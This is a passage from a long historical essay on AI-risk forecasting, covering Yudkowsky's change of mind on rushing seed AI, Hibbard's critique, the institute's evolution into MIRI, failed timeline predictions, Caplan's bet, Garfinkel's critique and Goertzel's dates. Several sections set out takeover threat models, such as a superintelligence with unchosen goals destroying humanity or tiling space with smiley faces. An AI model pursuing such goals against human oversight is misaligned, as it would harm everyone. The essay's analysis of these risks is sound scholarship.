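Yudkowsky treated a famous disaster scenario in a similar way. Sceptics imagine an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and kills everyone by turning the solar system into a computer for the task. He pointed out that the story is frightening only because we all recognise the behaviour as unfriendly. An AI that fully understood how we make such judgements would recognise it too. But it would also have to care, which is the step he had missed in 1997. He devoted about 150 pages to designing goals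 that would make it care.

In 2008 Yudkowsky recalled that at this stage he had seen Friendly AI as insurance against an "unlikely event". His readers in 2001 would probably not have guessed this, because he told them that the future of humanity was at stake. He could have believed both if he thought failure would be terrible but did not really expect it, and he says in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that this was how he felt.

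The institute was still in a hurry. When it announced its tax-exempt status that spring, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, it said it was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects. It gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity". Yudkowsky told McCullagh that the institute had something "pretty near the code level". A well-known researcher McCullagh asked for comment replied, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought making a machine reasonably intelligent would be so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

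But the safety work was already delaying the code. On the day the article appeared, Yudkowsky told a volunteer that work on Flare, the programming language for the seed AI, could not start without a full-time manager, and that he had been too busy with Friendly AI. The institute launched Flare in July 2001 and shelved it less than a year later, according to the copied Wikipedia article, because its analysts decided that inventing a new language only showed how little they understood the theory. Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003.

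### Why speed became a danger

Yudkowsky dated his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked again at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw what they would have done if they had worked. Earlier in 2002 he had still thought the old plan might have gone well.

The argument that changed his mind starts by separating intelligence from goals. Intelligence here means the ability to find actions that lead to a given result, and it doesn't determine which result to aim for. If a machine is very good at making people happy and someone reverses the part that ranks outcomes, it will be just as good at making them miserable, and it will still know everything it knew before, including what it knew about ethics.

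Moral arguments work on people because people already care about things like fairness or the suffering of others. A machine that cared about none of these things could understand a moral argument and not act on it. In 1997 Yudkowsky had taken "right" to mean whatever would compel any mind, but there may be nothing that every mind would find compelling.

An AI would therefore get its goals from its design, including the parts of the design that nobody had thought about. His early plan was to try everything that might work, from improvised rules of thumb to simulated evolution, preferably all at once. An AI built this way would have had goals that nobody had chosen. Few possible goals leave room for people, and nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more matter and energy, including what people are using. A superintelligence could therefore destroy humanity without hostility, while pursuing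 some other goal.

If any superintelligence would be good, it makes sense to hurry, because each year of delay adds to the risk that nanotechnology comes first. But if only a carefully designed one would be good, hurrying makes the project more likely to build one that isn't. On the reading used above, Yudkowsky's own probabilities give an AI an 82.5% chance of arriving before nanotechnology if it is ready at the start of 2005, and a 17.5% chance if it is ready at the end of 2013. The table assumes, as he did, that nanotechnology would kill everyone if it came first. The chances of good goals in the last row are invented.

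| Assumption | Chance of a good outcome, AI ready in 2005 | Chance of a good outcome, AI ready in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| every superintelligence is good | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| good goals: 1% if rushed, 50% if careful | 0.8% | 8.8% |

In the second case, the careful project usually loses the race but is still about ten times as likely to end well. But this depends on how much the extra years help. With these dates, waiting is better only if it makes good goals at least 4.7 times as likely, so someone who thought care would only double that chance should still have hurried.

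Yudkowsky wrote that he had been comparing himself with rival projects when he should have been asking whether his design was good enough, since even the best project in the world could still kill everyone. He had argued for accepting the risk of going ahead without full knowledge, but he now thought the risk had looked acceptable only because of his ignorance. He had to say "I'm not ready", which he found hard because people in the field respected working code, or at least a willingness to write some.

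The AI researcher Shane Legg objected in a comment under the post. He expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably lose to someone who didn't. He also thought researchers without a concrete design would miss important problems. Another reader answered that there is no point in finishing sooner with a plan that doesn't lead to a good outcome. That is a sufficient reason not to switch on a bad design, but it doesn't help if somebody else switches one on. Legg has so far been right about the order, since companies have built very capable systems while their methods for controlling those systems' goals are still imperfect.

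No known document from late 2002 announces the change. In a message of 9 December that year, quoted by another commenter, Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations work on improving human intelligence if someone would pay at least $100 million a year. Nobody would, and Moore's law kept "ticking", so the institute worked on AI. He evidently still felt short of time. The documents alone show only that the policy changed between April 2001, when he was "pretty near the code level", and May 2004.

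### Bill Hibbard's criticism

On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who agreed that AI could be dangerous, accused the institute of ignoring politics in its plans for safe AI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), he quoted Yudkowsky's prediction in *Creating Friendly AI* that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right.

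Hibbard thought this was naive about who would make the decisions. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments. Corporations would design their AIs to pursue profit, and governments would design theirs to pursue political and military power. He thought only a public movement and a regulator with the power to monitor AI development could make these owners protect everyone else. He was right about the computers, whereas the institute had imagined a small private team, and Yudkowsky had expected in 2001 that a network of ordinary machines would be enough.

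Hibbard's other main criticism was technical. As he read it, *Creating Friendly AI* defined Friendliness by what an AI would conclude after studying most of humanity closely enough to separate what all people share from what varies between them. Only a superintelligence could do that. Until it became one, the AI would have to learn by some other standard, which Yudkowsky left to the programmers. This is a serious gap, because an AI that learned bad values before becoming superintelligent might never go on to apply the definition.

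The institute answered the political point by asking Hibbard to draft a regulation that a government could enforce, and he did. One defender of the guidelines answered the technical point by saying that they were meant for minds that derive their own values. Hibbard replied that values can only be derived from other values. Yudkowsky had dismissed the same objection in 1997, but by 2003 his own reasoning about goals should have led him to agree with it. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, suggested that much of the dispute depended on how quickly the Singularity would develop. Presumably he meant that a regulator could act if the change took years, but not if a machine went from harmless to unstoppable in an afternoon.

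Yudkowsky's later attack on Hibbard's own proposal was a stronger reply. Hibbard wanted to train machines to recognise human happiness in faces and voices, and to make that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence with such a goal might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces, and that by then it would be too late to correct it by frowning. Hibbard objected that this assumed a poor implementation. Yudkowsky replied that by the same standard he could claim that Friendly AI needed only a computer program, and call the choice of program an implementation issue. He was right that the difficulty lay in specifying the goal, but this left open Hibbard's question about who would get to specify it.

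### Recruiting programmers for a project that could not start

The first public document that clearly shows the new policy is a May 2004 bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), by Tyler Emerson, the institute's new executive director. The institute still aimed to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, a Friendly seed AI. But Emerson wrote that it would not begin any project that might threaten humanity's survival until it had "been proven" that the result would be good for everyone. He reported that the AI's design was nearly complete and that the theory of Friendliness needed much more work.

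Taken literally, that rule is very strict, since nobody has ever proved such a thing about any technology. The claim about the design was as hard to check as Yudkowsky's claim in 2001 to be near the code level. The institute still wanted to accelerate the Singularity as well as protect it. Elsewhere in the bulletin, Emerson wrote that people who want to accelerate the Singularity should accelerate AI, and that people who want to protect it should protect AI by making it Friendly.

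The institute was also recruiting programmers for a project that its own rule did not yet allow it to start. Emerson directed readers to a text called "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer" and asked for "the very best we can find". The team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. The gifts Emerson listed for March and April came to about $9,000, and he was looking for major donors to match up to $10,000 more. All of the money was for a subsistence salary so that Yudkowsky could finish the theory.

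### From programmers to rationality

The institute's work on rationality grew out of the same search for staff. In April 2003, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract "extremely bright programmers". Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky used it for a long series of posts on how to reason well. He started the website LessWrong with these posts in February 2009 and finished the series that April.

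The subject also followed from Yudkowsky's view of his own mistake. In 1997 he had been good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but had never examined his own as severely. If an ordinary lapse like that could lead someone to build a machine that killed everyone, then teaching people to reason better was a way of making AI safer. A hostile commenter under the 2008 post objected that Yudkowsky now held a position "that is never put to the test". The commenter was unfair about the reasons but right that the position went untested. Outsiders could tell whether someone who promised a seed AI by 2010 had missed the deadline, but they had no comparable way to check whether the institute was getting closer to a theory of Friendliness.

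Meanwhile, the institute temporarily returned to supporting work on building AI. It made Goertzel its director of research in 2007, and in 2008 it helped fund the launch of OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI. Eleven interns worked on it that summer. That October, Yudkowsky's account of learning to say "I'm not ready" was online, while others were writing code for general AI with the institute's support. Goertzel never accepted that building had to wait, and he stepped down in 2010 after the institute had lost interest in OpenCog.

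By then the institute's other work had moved far from programming. Its *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (December 2009) invited fellows to study decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". The phrase implies that the institute now regarded some AI research as too dangerous to hand to visitors. *Singularity Summit* (2010), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the institute's mission as lowering the risks of AI. Some of its plans had little to do with AI. When GiveWell (2011) asked for a full list of activities, the staff began with a proposed panel of experts on subjects such as nutrition, followed by two books on rationality that Yudkowsky was writing.

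### The new name

Timelines also lists the purposes that the institute gave on its tax returns, shortened here after the first.

| Tax years | Stated purpose | Main projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | seed AI design, Flare, theory of Friendliness |
| 2007–2009 | develop safe and stable self-modifying general AI; build up a research community | Singularity Summit conferences, OpenCog, writing on rationality |
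| 2010–2012 | develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI; improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology | LessWrong, visiting fellows, Singularity Summit |
| from 2013 | ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact | mathematics of Friendly AI |

The institute's public statements about dates became vaguer over the same period. In 2001 it gave a range of 2005 to 2020. That year Yudkowsky also told McCullagh that he would not be surprised if the next day's sunrise were the last. He also said that if AI took another 50 years, people would have 50 years to plan for it. As the second remark shows, Friendly AI made the date less important, because the work was worth doing whenever AI arrived. In the 2004 bulletin Emerson named no year and guessed only that AI would come before devices that link brains to computers. In 2009 the institute opened a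 website called The Uncertain Future, where visitors could enter their own assumptions about the next hundred years and see what they implied.

The Singularity Institute's 2011 strategic plan listed safety first among the institute's values. The institute had not given up the idea of building an AI. A 2012 post, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, set out a plan to try out candidates for three months and pick the best few. In 2004 the institute had advertised for software engineers who also understood cognitive science, but in June 2012, according to *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, it was looking for young people who could invent new mathematics, because Friendly AI needed mathematics that did not yet exist.

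In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced it had bought the Singularity Summit. On 30 January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that April it said it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research. Its new statement of purpose listed four tasks: research, raising awareness, giving advice and, "as necessary", building a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals.

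## After the dates passed: Yudkowsky stops naming years, and critics examine his record

After 2001 Yudkowsky largely stopped giving years for superintelligence. He had predicted nanotechnology by 2010 and a superhuman AI by 2020 at the latest, and neither arrived on time. He disowned these predictions along with the rest of his early writing, and later argued that nobody should name years. Critics have questioned whether that was the right lesson to draw from his early predictions.

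### The disavowal and the debate with Hanson

On his personal website, Yudkowsky tells visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. The notice covers everything from those years, not only his dates for superintelligence, so readers can't tell from it whether he thinks the dates were unreasonable when he gave them or merely turned out to be wrong.

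At least one belief behind Yudkowsky's early dates, that a tiny team would build the AI, outlasted 2001. That year he had expected to build it himself on a network of ordinary computers. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, quotes a text the institute used to recruit programmers around 2004. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that his latest theory of AI would save time and might let the project manage with fewer people, as long as they were brilliant. The passage gives no year for superintelligence.

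In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how suddenly things would change once an AI began to improve itself, and whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. They did not debate which year this would happen. In the book version, Yudkowsky describes a small team that has a few deep insights, works in a basement for a while and produces an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data.

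Garfinkel lists the main reasons Yudkowsky gave. A person's genome fits into less than a gigabyte, and the brain doesn't look very complicated compared with a computer operating system. Humans seem to differ from chimpanzees by a small change in design, and natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind. These are decent reasons to think that a fairly short program could be intelligent, but they don't show that a few people could find it or that it would run without enormous computers.

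Garfinkel also reports that Yudkowsky thought economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. That reading is harsh, because in the reply Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky said the figure didn't sound right except at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected "some number of years" of work before the AI reached a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology. Even a millionfold improvement is an extreme prediction, but much less extreme than the one Hanson had put to him.

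Someone who expects a sudden jump in AI has a good reason not to name a year. Forecasters can extrapolate from past progress if AI improves gradually, but not if it depends on an insight that a few people will have in private. Yudkowsky could therefore drop his dates and keep most of the views behind them.

Neither man's view has held up completely. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, but it now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky admitted in 2021 that he must have forgotten his own claims were only lower bounds on what AI could do, judging by how he felt when AlphaGo and GPT-3 appeared. But those systems needed far more computing power than a team in a basement could afford.

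### Why he thinks naming years is harmful

Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of timing in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long imaginary dialogue. It attacks Cotra's forecast, which the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. He thinks people can sometimes foresee that a technology will arrive, but can rarely say when until it is about two years away. Some people foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945.

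In Yudkowsky's account, human-level AI arrives when the computing power available, which keeps rising, meets the computing power needed to build it, which keeps falling as researchers learn more. He says forecasters have a good graph of only the power available.

He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the smartest people have an IQ of 190, and somebody estimates that destroying the world currently takes 200. The ten-point gap would then close in 15 years. But the calculation depends on the 200, which is made up, and Yudkowsky argues that averaging several made-up numbers is no better.

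Yudkowsky brings up his own record reluctantly, in a dialogue. One character quotes the dates that "a certain teenaged futurist" gave in 1999 for a seed AI and a nanotechnological war. Another complains that the futurist gave no probabilities. Yudkowsky answers that almost nobody in 1999 was putting probability distributions on things, so it is unfair to hold him to a later standard.

This is a weak excuse. Less than a year after giving those dates, Yudkowsky told readers of *The Plan to Singularity* to express beliefs as curves and probabilities. He also gave a 95% range for the arrival of nanotechnology, which was still too early. Hanson, who argued with him on the same mailing list, had been writing about betting on scientific questions since 1990.

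By 2021 Yudkowsky considered naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that any probabilities he put into words would be stupider than his intuitions. He also thought that dates for AI were bad for people's mental health, and that others might cope with them less well than he did. When a character in his essay pressed him, he conceded that he behaved like someone whose median estimate was well before 2050. Elsewhere in the essay he guessed, with three question marks, that if the neural-network methods of the day did end the world, they would probably do it before 2040.

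### Can a wide range hide bad reasoning?

Yudkowsky gives his younger self credit for being plainly wrong and able to notice it. He writes that he could instead have avoided falsification by using "dignifiedly wide" probability distributions centred on dates that came from the same bad reasoning. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance by 2020 and spreads the rest over the following century doesn't have to admit a mistake in 2021, as one who simply says "2020" does.

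He also argues that a wide distribution isn't automatically a humble one. He imagines someone who reasons that because humans went at least 50,000 years without building AI, there is a 50% chance that it will arrive within the next 50,000. If the chance is the same every year, this person gives AI only about a 1.4% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which most people would call wildly overconfident. The example refutes the idea that anyone who doubts their own forecast should just spread it over more years.

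But it also shows that wide distributions can fail. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The report therefore gave a 90% chance that it would not arrive by 2031. If it does arrive by then, a rival who had given 50% will deserve five times as much credit as Cotra. If it doesn't, Cotra will deserve 1.8 times as much as the rival. Her forecast can therefore do much worse than a rival's, even though there is no single date on which it would become false.

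Yudkowsky's own practice is much harder to check. He wrote that he had "literally" not tried to make his brain produce a middle year, so he can't be scored even partially. If wide ranges protect bad reasoning from falsification, refusing to give a range protects it more. He did take a position when he called Cotra's dates too late, so the fair defense that someone who makes no forecast has nothing to hide doesn't fully apply to him.

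By his own account, Yudkowsky changed his mind about speed in late 2002, before any of his dates for AI or nanotechnology had passed, so his main lesson did not come from a failed date. He noticed the mistake by re-examining an argument, which someone who forecast with wide probability distributions could also have done.

The essay contains one real correction to his forecasting. Yudkowsky wrote that he tried to move his dates for AI a little later because he had observed "that actual Time seems to run slower" than his guesses, but he didn't say how much later.

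Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra has held up in part. He singled out her assumption that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed every two to three years, suspecting it was a loose parameter that happened to produce a respectable thirty-year wait. This was her least accurate number, because algorithms improved much faster. Astral Codex Ten no longer considers her date in the 2050s plausible and puts most of the current debate between the late 2020s and the 2040s, earlier than her estimate, as Yudkowsky predicted.

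However, Yudkowsky was wrong to say that Cotra's model was beyond repair, because with corrected numbers it gives 2030. Astral Codex Ten also judged that most of Cotra's assumptions held up and that most of her challengers were mistaken. One of Yudkowsky's side predictions looks doubtful. He mostly suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size Cotra proposed would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. Language models have gone well beyond GPT-4, but their developers have also added new training methods, so their progress doesn't quite test his prediction.

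### The bet with Bryan Caplan

After 2001, Yudkowsky put his name to a specific year once, in a bet with Bryan Caplan, an economist who had won all his public bets. Caplan paid him $100 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned" AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. In the bet, "nonaligned" means outside human control and using most of humanity's future resources for things of little human value.

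Yudkowsky wrote the terms carefully. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world in a particular way, but not if they only build one and release it. Anyone who inherits more than $200 from Yudkowsky also inherits the debt. Caplan later made the same bet with another man for $250. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan called the rule about surviving humans the central term.

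*Biological Anchors* treats the bet as even odds on doom by 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". That is right if we ignore interest, since Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't. But he also has the use of the money for thirteen years. At a hypothetical real interest rate of 2%, he breaks even if the chance of doom by 2030 is about 35%. At 5.5%, he breaks even with no chance of doom, because the $100 would grow to $200. Caplan said that for him it was mainly a bet that rates would stay below that level, and the economist Scott Sumner commented that without the publicity it was just a loan.

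Yudkowsky's own explanation makes the bet even weaker evidence of what he expected. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky proposed the new bet to exploit Caplan's luck and his own lack of it. In a comment under the announcement, he stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He added that when he joked to himself about what to request, a world that lasted until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask for. This is only a hint that he expected a fairly early date.

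The bet also concerns extinction, not the arrival of superintelligence. If a superintelligence appears in 2028 and people survive it, Yudkowsky will lose, even though an early date would have been correct. Another commenter said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get back $1,000 plus inflation if someone created a nonaligned superintelligence and the world was not destroyed. That bet has no deadline, so it fits Yudkowsky's later position better. He was offering long odds on what superintelligence would do, not on when it would arrive.

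### Garfinkel's case against deferring to him

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay on "death with dignity", in which he treated human extinction from AI as practically certain. Garfinkel thought many people were frightened because Yudkowsky believed this, rather than because of his arguments. In his post that June, Garfinkel argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He himself put the risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

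Garfinkel gave six examples from Yudkowsky's record, two of which he considered clear failures. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably cause human extinction, and had founded an institute largely for that reason. Then, in 2001, he had expected his small team to build a superhuman AI, probably by 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel saw a pattern of dramatic predictions made with too much confidence. He thought the nanotechnology case was especially relevant because Yudkowsky was again saying that a new technology would almost certainly kill everyone soon.

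Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected strongly in the comments. He compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly opinion in a high-school essay, and said he could find worse in the past of every leading figure in effective altruism, the movement whose forum carried Garfinkel's post. At school, Habryka had believed that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year.

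Yudkowsky was about twenty, so his age matters somewhat, but the comparison with schoolwork doesn't hold. Garfinkel answered that very few people that age decide a technology will kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. Yudkowsky had already conceded much of this in the 2021 essay. He wrote that he would like to say he had been just a reckless teenager in 1999, but that he had been wrong as "a minor public intellectual", whom people were inviting to discussions of the Singularity and mentioning in books.

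Habryka's second defence was that the 2001 prediction was hedged. The institute had called its range of 2005 to 2020 "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding, and he thought it read more like a 70% range than a 90% one. If the remaining probability was split evenly between earlier and later dates, a 70% range left a 15% chance of a later arrival, three times the 5% left by a 90% range. The funding condition is also relevant, since the institute never had much money.

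But Yudkowsky was more confident elsewhere. In 2001 he had treated 2025 as a safely late date, which is hard to reconcile with a serious chance of missing 2020. He gave his range for nanotechnology at 95% confidence, so it can't be defended as a 70% range, and it is better evidence of overconfidence than the sentence about 2010 that Garfinkel quoted.

Habryka also pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned these views many times. Another reader replied that disowning an opinion does not erase a bad prediction from someone's record. Habryka answered that we would surely trust Yudkowsky less if he had said he was merely unlucky and would predict the same again. Both are right, because the misses still count but are weaker evidence about his present judgement if he has corrected what caused them.

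Garfinkel's most important charge is that Yudkowsky corrected a different mistake from the ones in his forecasts. Yudkowsky's autobiographical posts of 2008 on Overcoming Bias explain why he took so long to see that a superintelligence might be dangerous, but not why he expected one by 2010 or why he was so sure about nanotechnology. Garfinkel knew of no public writing in which Yudkowsky took these forecasting errors into account.

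Garfinkel's criticism is too strong for AI dates. In the 2021 essay, six months before Garfinkel's post, Yudkowsky had said that the method failed when "a certain teenager" (himself) tried it, and that he now moved his own dates later. Habryka cited the passage about 1999 as a straightforward admission of error. That is generous, because Yudkowsky spends much of the passage explaining why he would rather not discuss the case, but he does acknowledge the error. The criticism holds for nanotechnology, where he mentions the failed date but draws no lesson from it.

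I think the nanotechnology case is good evidence that Yudkowsky was overconfident about timing, and weaker evidence that he may be overconfident about AI catastrophe. Nobody has built the machines he had in mind, so his date has failed, but his claim that they would be catastrophic remains untested. He has also stopped giving dates, so the failed one tells us less about his current claims. But he reached his high probability of catastrophe by imagining a war he admitted he could not picture in detail, and refusing to name years does not correct that habit.

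Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought the whole approach was unfair. He argued that counting misses favours people who contributed little, because those who never make bold claims never have a bad record, and he called a mixed record "the price of entry" in a new field. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought people should defer to him about which ideas to take seriously. He also thought that even halving Yudkowsky's probabilities would rarely change a decision.

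Another commenter disagreed, using a numerical example. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, preventing an engineered pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, so the work loses almost all its value, whereas at 50% it loses only half. A funder choosing between the two causes therefore needs the probability, and Ngo's distinction doesn't help much with that choice.

Habryka's complaint about cherry-picking is true, but Garfinkel had used the word himself in a heading and had warned that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Garfinkel explained in a later comment that he had read old papers and mailing lists some years earlier and been surprised by how many confident beliefs had proved wrong. He first meant to present his examples as the main predictions that had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, then realised he couldn't defend that claim and kept the ones that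 had come to mind.

He also conceded that he had hardly argued for his post's conclusion that Yudkowsky's record roughly cancelled out his long experience and early insight. He said he should either have defended that weighting or offered the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability, and that he would have rewritten or dropped one of the disputed examples. He still held that Yudkowsky tended towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that being first to take an idea seriously does not make someone the best judge of it. The early dates support this narrower conclusion well.

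### "Easy calls and hard calls"

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that people would by default lose control of a superhuman AI, but hard to predict when one will arrive. In the book's online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they write that such an AI might take another ten years, or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow.

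They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They also point to the forecasting website Metaculus, where the community's date for general AI fell from 2049 to 2037 between 2021 and 2022, and to 2033 a year later. They take this as a warning that progress can surprise forecasters, and don't extend the trend to predict a date themselves.

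When Good Morning America (2025) covered the book, Yudkowsky said that the major technology companies claimed superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Readers who quote this estimate as his own are mistaken. MIRI says elsewhere that it gives little weight to such claims because companies can always hype their products.

MIRI itself is slightly more specific. In *The Problem*, from August 2025, its staff write that they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. According to a forum copy, they wrote it independently of the book. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* gives a similar estimate, in which two or five years would not surprise them but more than twenty would. They say they have no formal method for calculating a year. They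 are guessing from recent progress and from the money and people now going into AI.

On that page MIRI also gives Yudkowsky's best guess that superintelligence still requires between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. He attaches no date to this guess. If three such innovations arrive and superintelligence doesn't, he will have been wrong, though people might well disagree about which innovations count.

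MIRI argues that governments must act before anybody knows the date, since the uncertainty may last until it is too late. That is reasonable, because a precaution can be worth taking even if the danger might be twenty years away. But the date still affects which precautions make sense, since a treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate wouldn't help against a danger that arrives in three.

These statements give wide ranges without probabilities, the kind of forecast Yudkowsky criticised in 2021. They resemble Vinge's "I'll be surprised", except that Vinge gave calendar years to keep his deadline fixed. MIRI's "more than twenty years" means after about 2045 if we count from 2025, but the page that gives the two-, five- and twenty-year figures is undated, so a reader who finds it in 2030 could take it to mean after about 2050.

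## Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg: dates from people building general AI

Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg make a useful comparison with the Singularity Institute because they belonged to the same circle, gave their own dates and never stopped trying to build general AI. In the late 1990s both worked for Webmind, an AI company Goertzel had co-founded. Goertzel took part in the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, and Legg argued with the same people on blogs. After Webmind, Goertzel ran the company Novamente and started OpenCog, an open-source project the institute helped fund. Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and in 2010 co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought.

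Goertzel and Legg call their goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’* credits Goertzel with coining the term, but Legg suggested it to him.

### Ten years, "if we really tried"

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", a timeline he made conditional on people really, really trying. The New Atlantis (2009) reported him saying at the October 2009 Singularity Summit that he had just seven years left. Both statements point to 2016. But if the ten years begin when people start trying, and they hadn't started by 2009, he should still have had ten years left. By counting down, he treated a conditional date as an ordinary forecast, and that forecast failed.

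In another talk from around 2007, he chose 2020 as the date for powerful AGI, if somebody made a serious effort to fund the field. He thought Novamente might build it in five years with enough money.

In an October 2010 blog post, Goertzel (2010) made his condition much more precise by estimating what rapid progress would cost. He wanted 33 people at an average of $130,000 a year, or about $4.3 million in total, and hardware and an office would bring the annual budget to $5 million. Five years of this would cost $25 million in most of the United States, $35 million in Silicon Valley, and as little as $10 million abroad. With that funding he expected to build an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character that people could teach, study and develop further. He thought this might take three to eight years, but he was sure that he could show dramatic progress within three to five.

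This claim is much better than the one about trying, because a rich person could have tested it. Goertzel had spoken to several rich people who were interested but not confident enough to pay. He imagined them asking an AI expert at the local university, who would say that human-level AI was centuries away. He also imagined them opening Kurzweil's book, finding the date 2029, and seeing no reason to worry about it until 2025.

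Goertzel's predictions since 2024 are no longer conditional on funding. Futurism quoted him telling a 2024 conference that human-level AGI was plausible within "the next three to eight years". According to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, he thought 2029 or 2030 most likely. In January 2026, in Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, he called a breakthrough that year "possible, not probable" and gave 2027 or 2028 as his best guess. In a debate with Liron Shapira, who thinks superintelligent AI may well kill everyone, he gave 2029.

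| Stated in | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | positive Singularity | 2016 | people really try |
| around 2007 | powerful AGI | 2020 | serious funding for the field |
| 2010 | AGI toddler | 3 to 8 years after the start | about $25 million |
| 2024 | human-level AGI | 2027–2032, most likely 2029 or 2030 | none |
| 2026 | human-level AGI | 2027 or 2028 | none |

His later forecasts are riskier, since the 2024 one will be wrong if human-level AGI doesn't exist by the end of 2032. The "three to five years" forecast in TechRadar is harder to score because a reader has to know when he made it.

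### What could have counted against the condition

Evidence can count against a conditional date even if nobody meets the condition. If a certain amount of work is supposed to produce a certain result, a project that does a good part of that work should get part of the way there.

Webmind is the best test of Goertzel's 2010 plan, which called for 33 people to work for five years, or 165 person-years. By his account, Webmind had a 45-person AGI research team at some time between 1998 and 2001, and it was already working on the design that the 2010 plan was meant to finish. If the team was that large for three years, it did 135 person-years of work. So he may already have had about four-fifths of the labour he was asking for, without producing a toddler-level AI. He could fairly reply that computers were far slower in 2000 and that the team had learned what not to do, but the result should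 have made him less confident that five more years would be enough.

Goertzel wrote that his estimate of the remaining work had hardly changed in five years and probably wouldn't change much in the next five. Yet he and his colleagues had spent those years writing software, and thought they had built about 40% of the design. If that work had brought them closer, the estimate should have fallen. He explained that they had mostly built the parts that Novamente's customers needed, and that 40% of a brain doesn't give 40% of its abilities. This is plausible, but it also means that an outsider couldn't learn much from watching the percentage rise.

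In December 2017 SingularityNET, which Goertzel had founded as a network for trading AI services, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. That was slightly more than he had said the work would cost in Silicon Valley, but the money was for building the network and not for the team he had described in 2010, so this wasn't a clean test either.

If "we" in the 2006 talk meant humanity rather than his own team, people have now tried very hard. Companies have spent thousands of times what Goertzel asked for, though mostly on large neural networks, not designs like his. The success of these networks supports his old view that general AI mainly needed more effort, but it doesn't support his design. In his January 2026 article he still thought that larger language models probably wouldn't reach AGI by themselves, and he named Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, among the alternatives. The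 NESS (2024), a sceptics' blog, found the Hyperon part of his case the most compelling because it concerned actual software, but called expecting AGI from it within a few years "a huge leap".

### Goertzel rejects the "Scary Idea"

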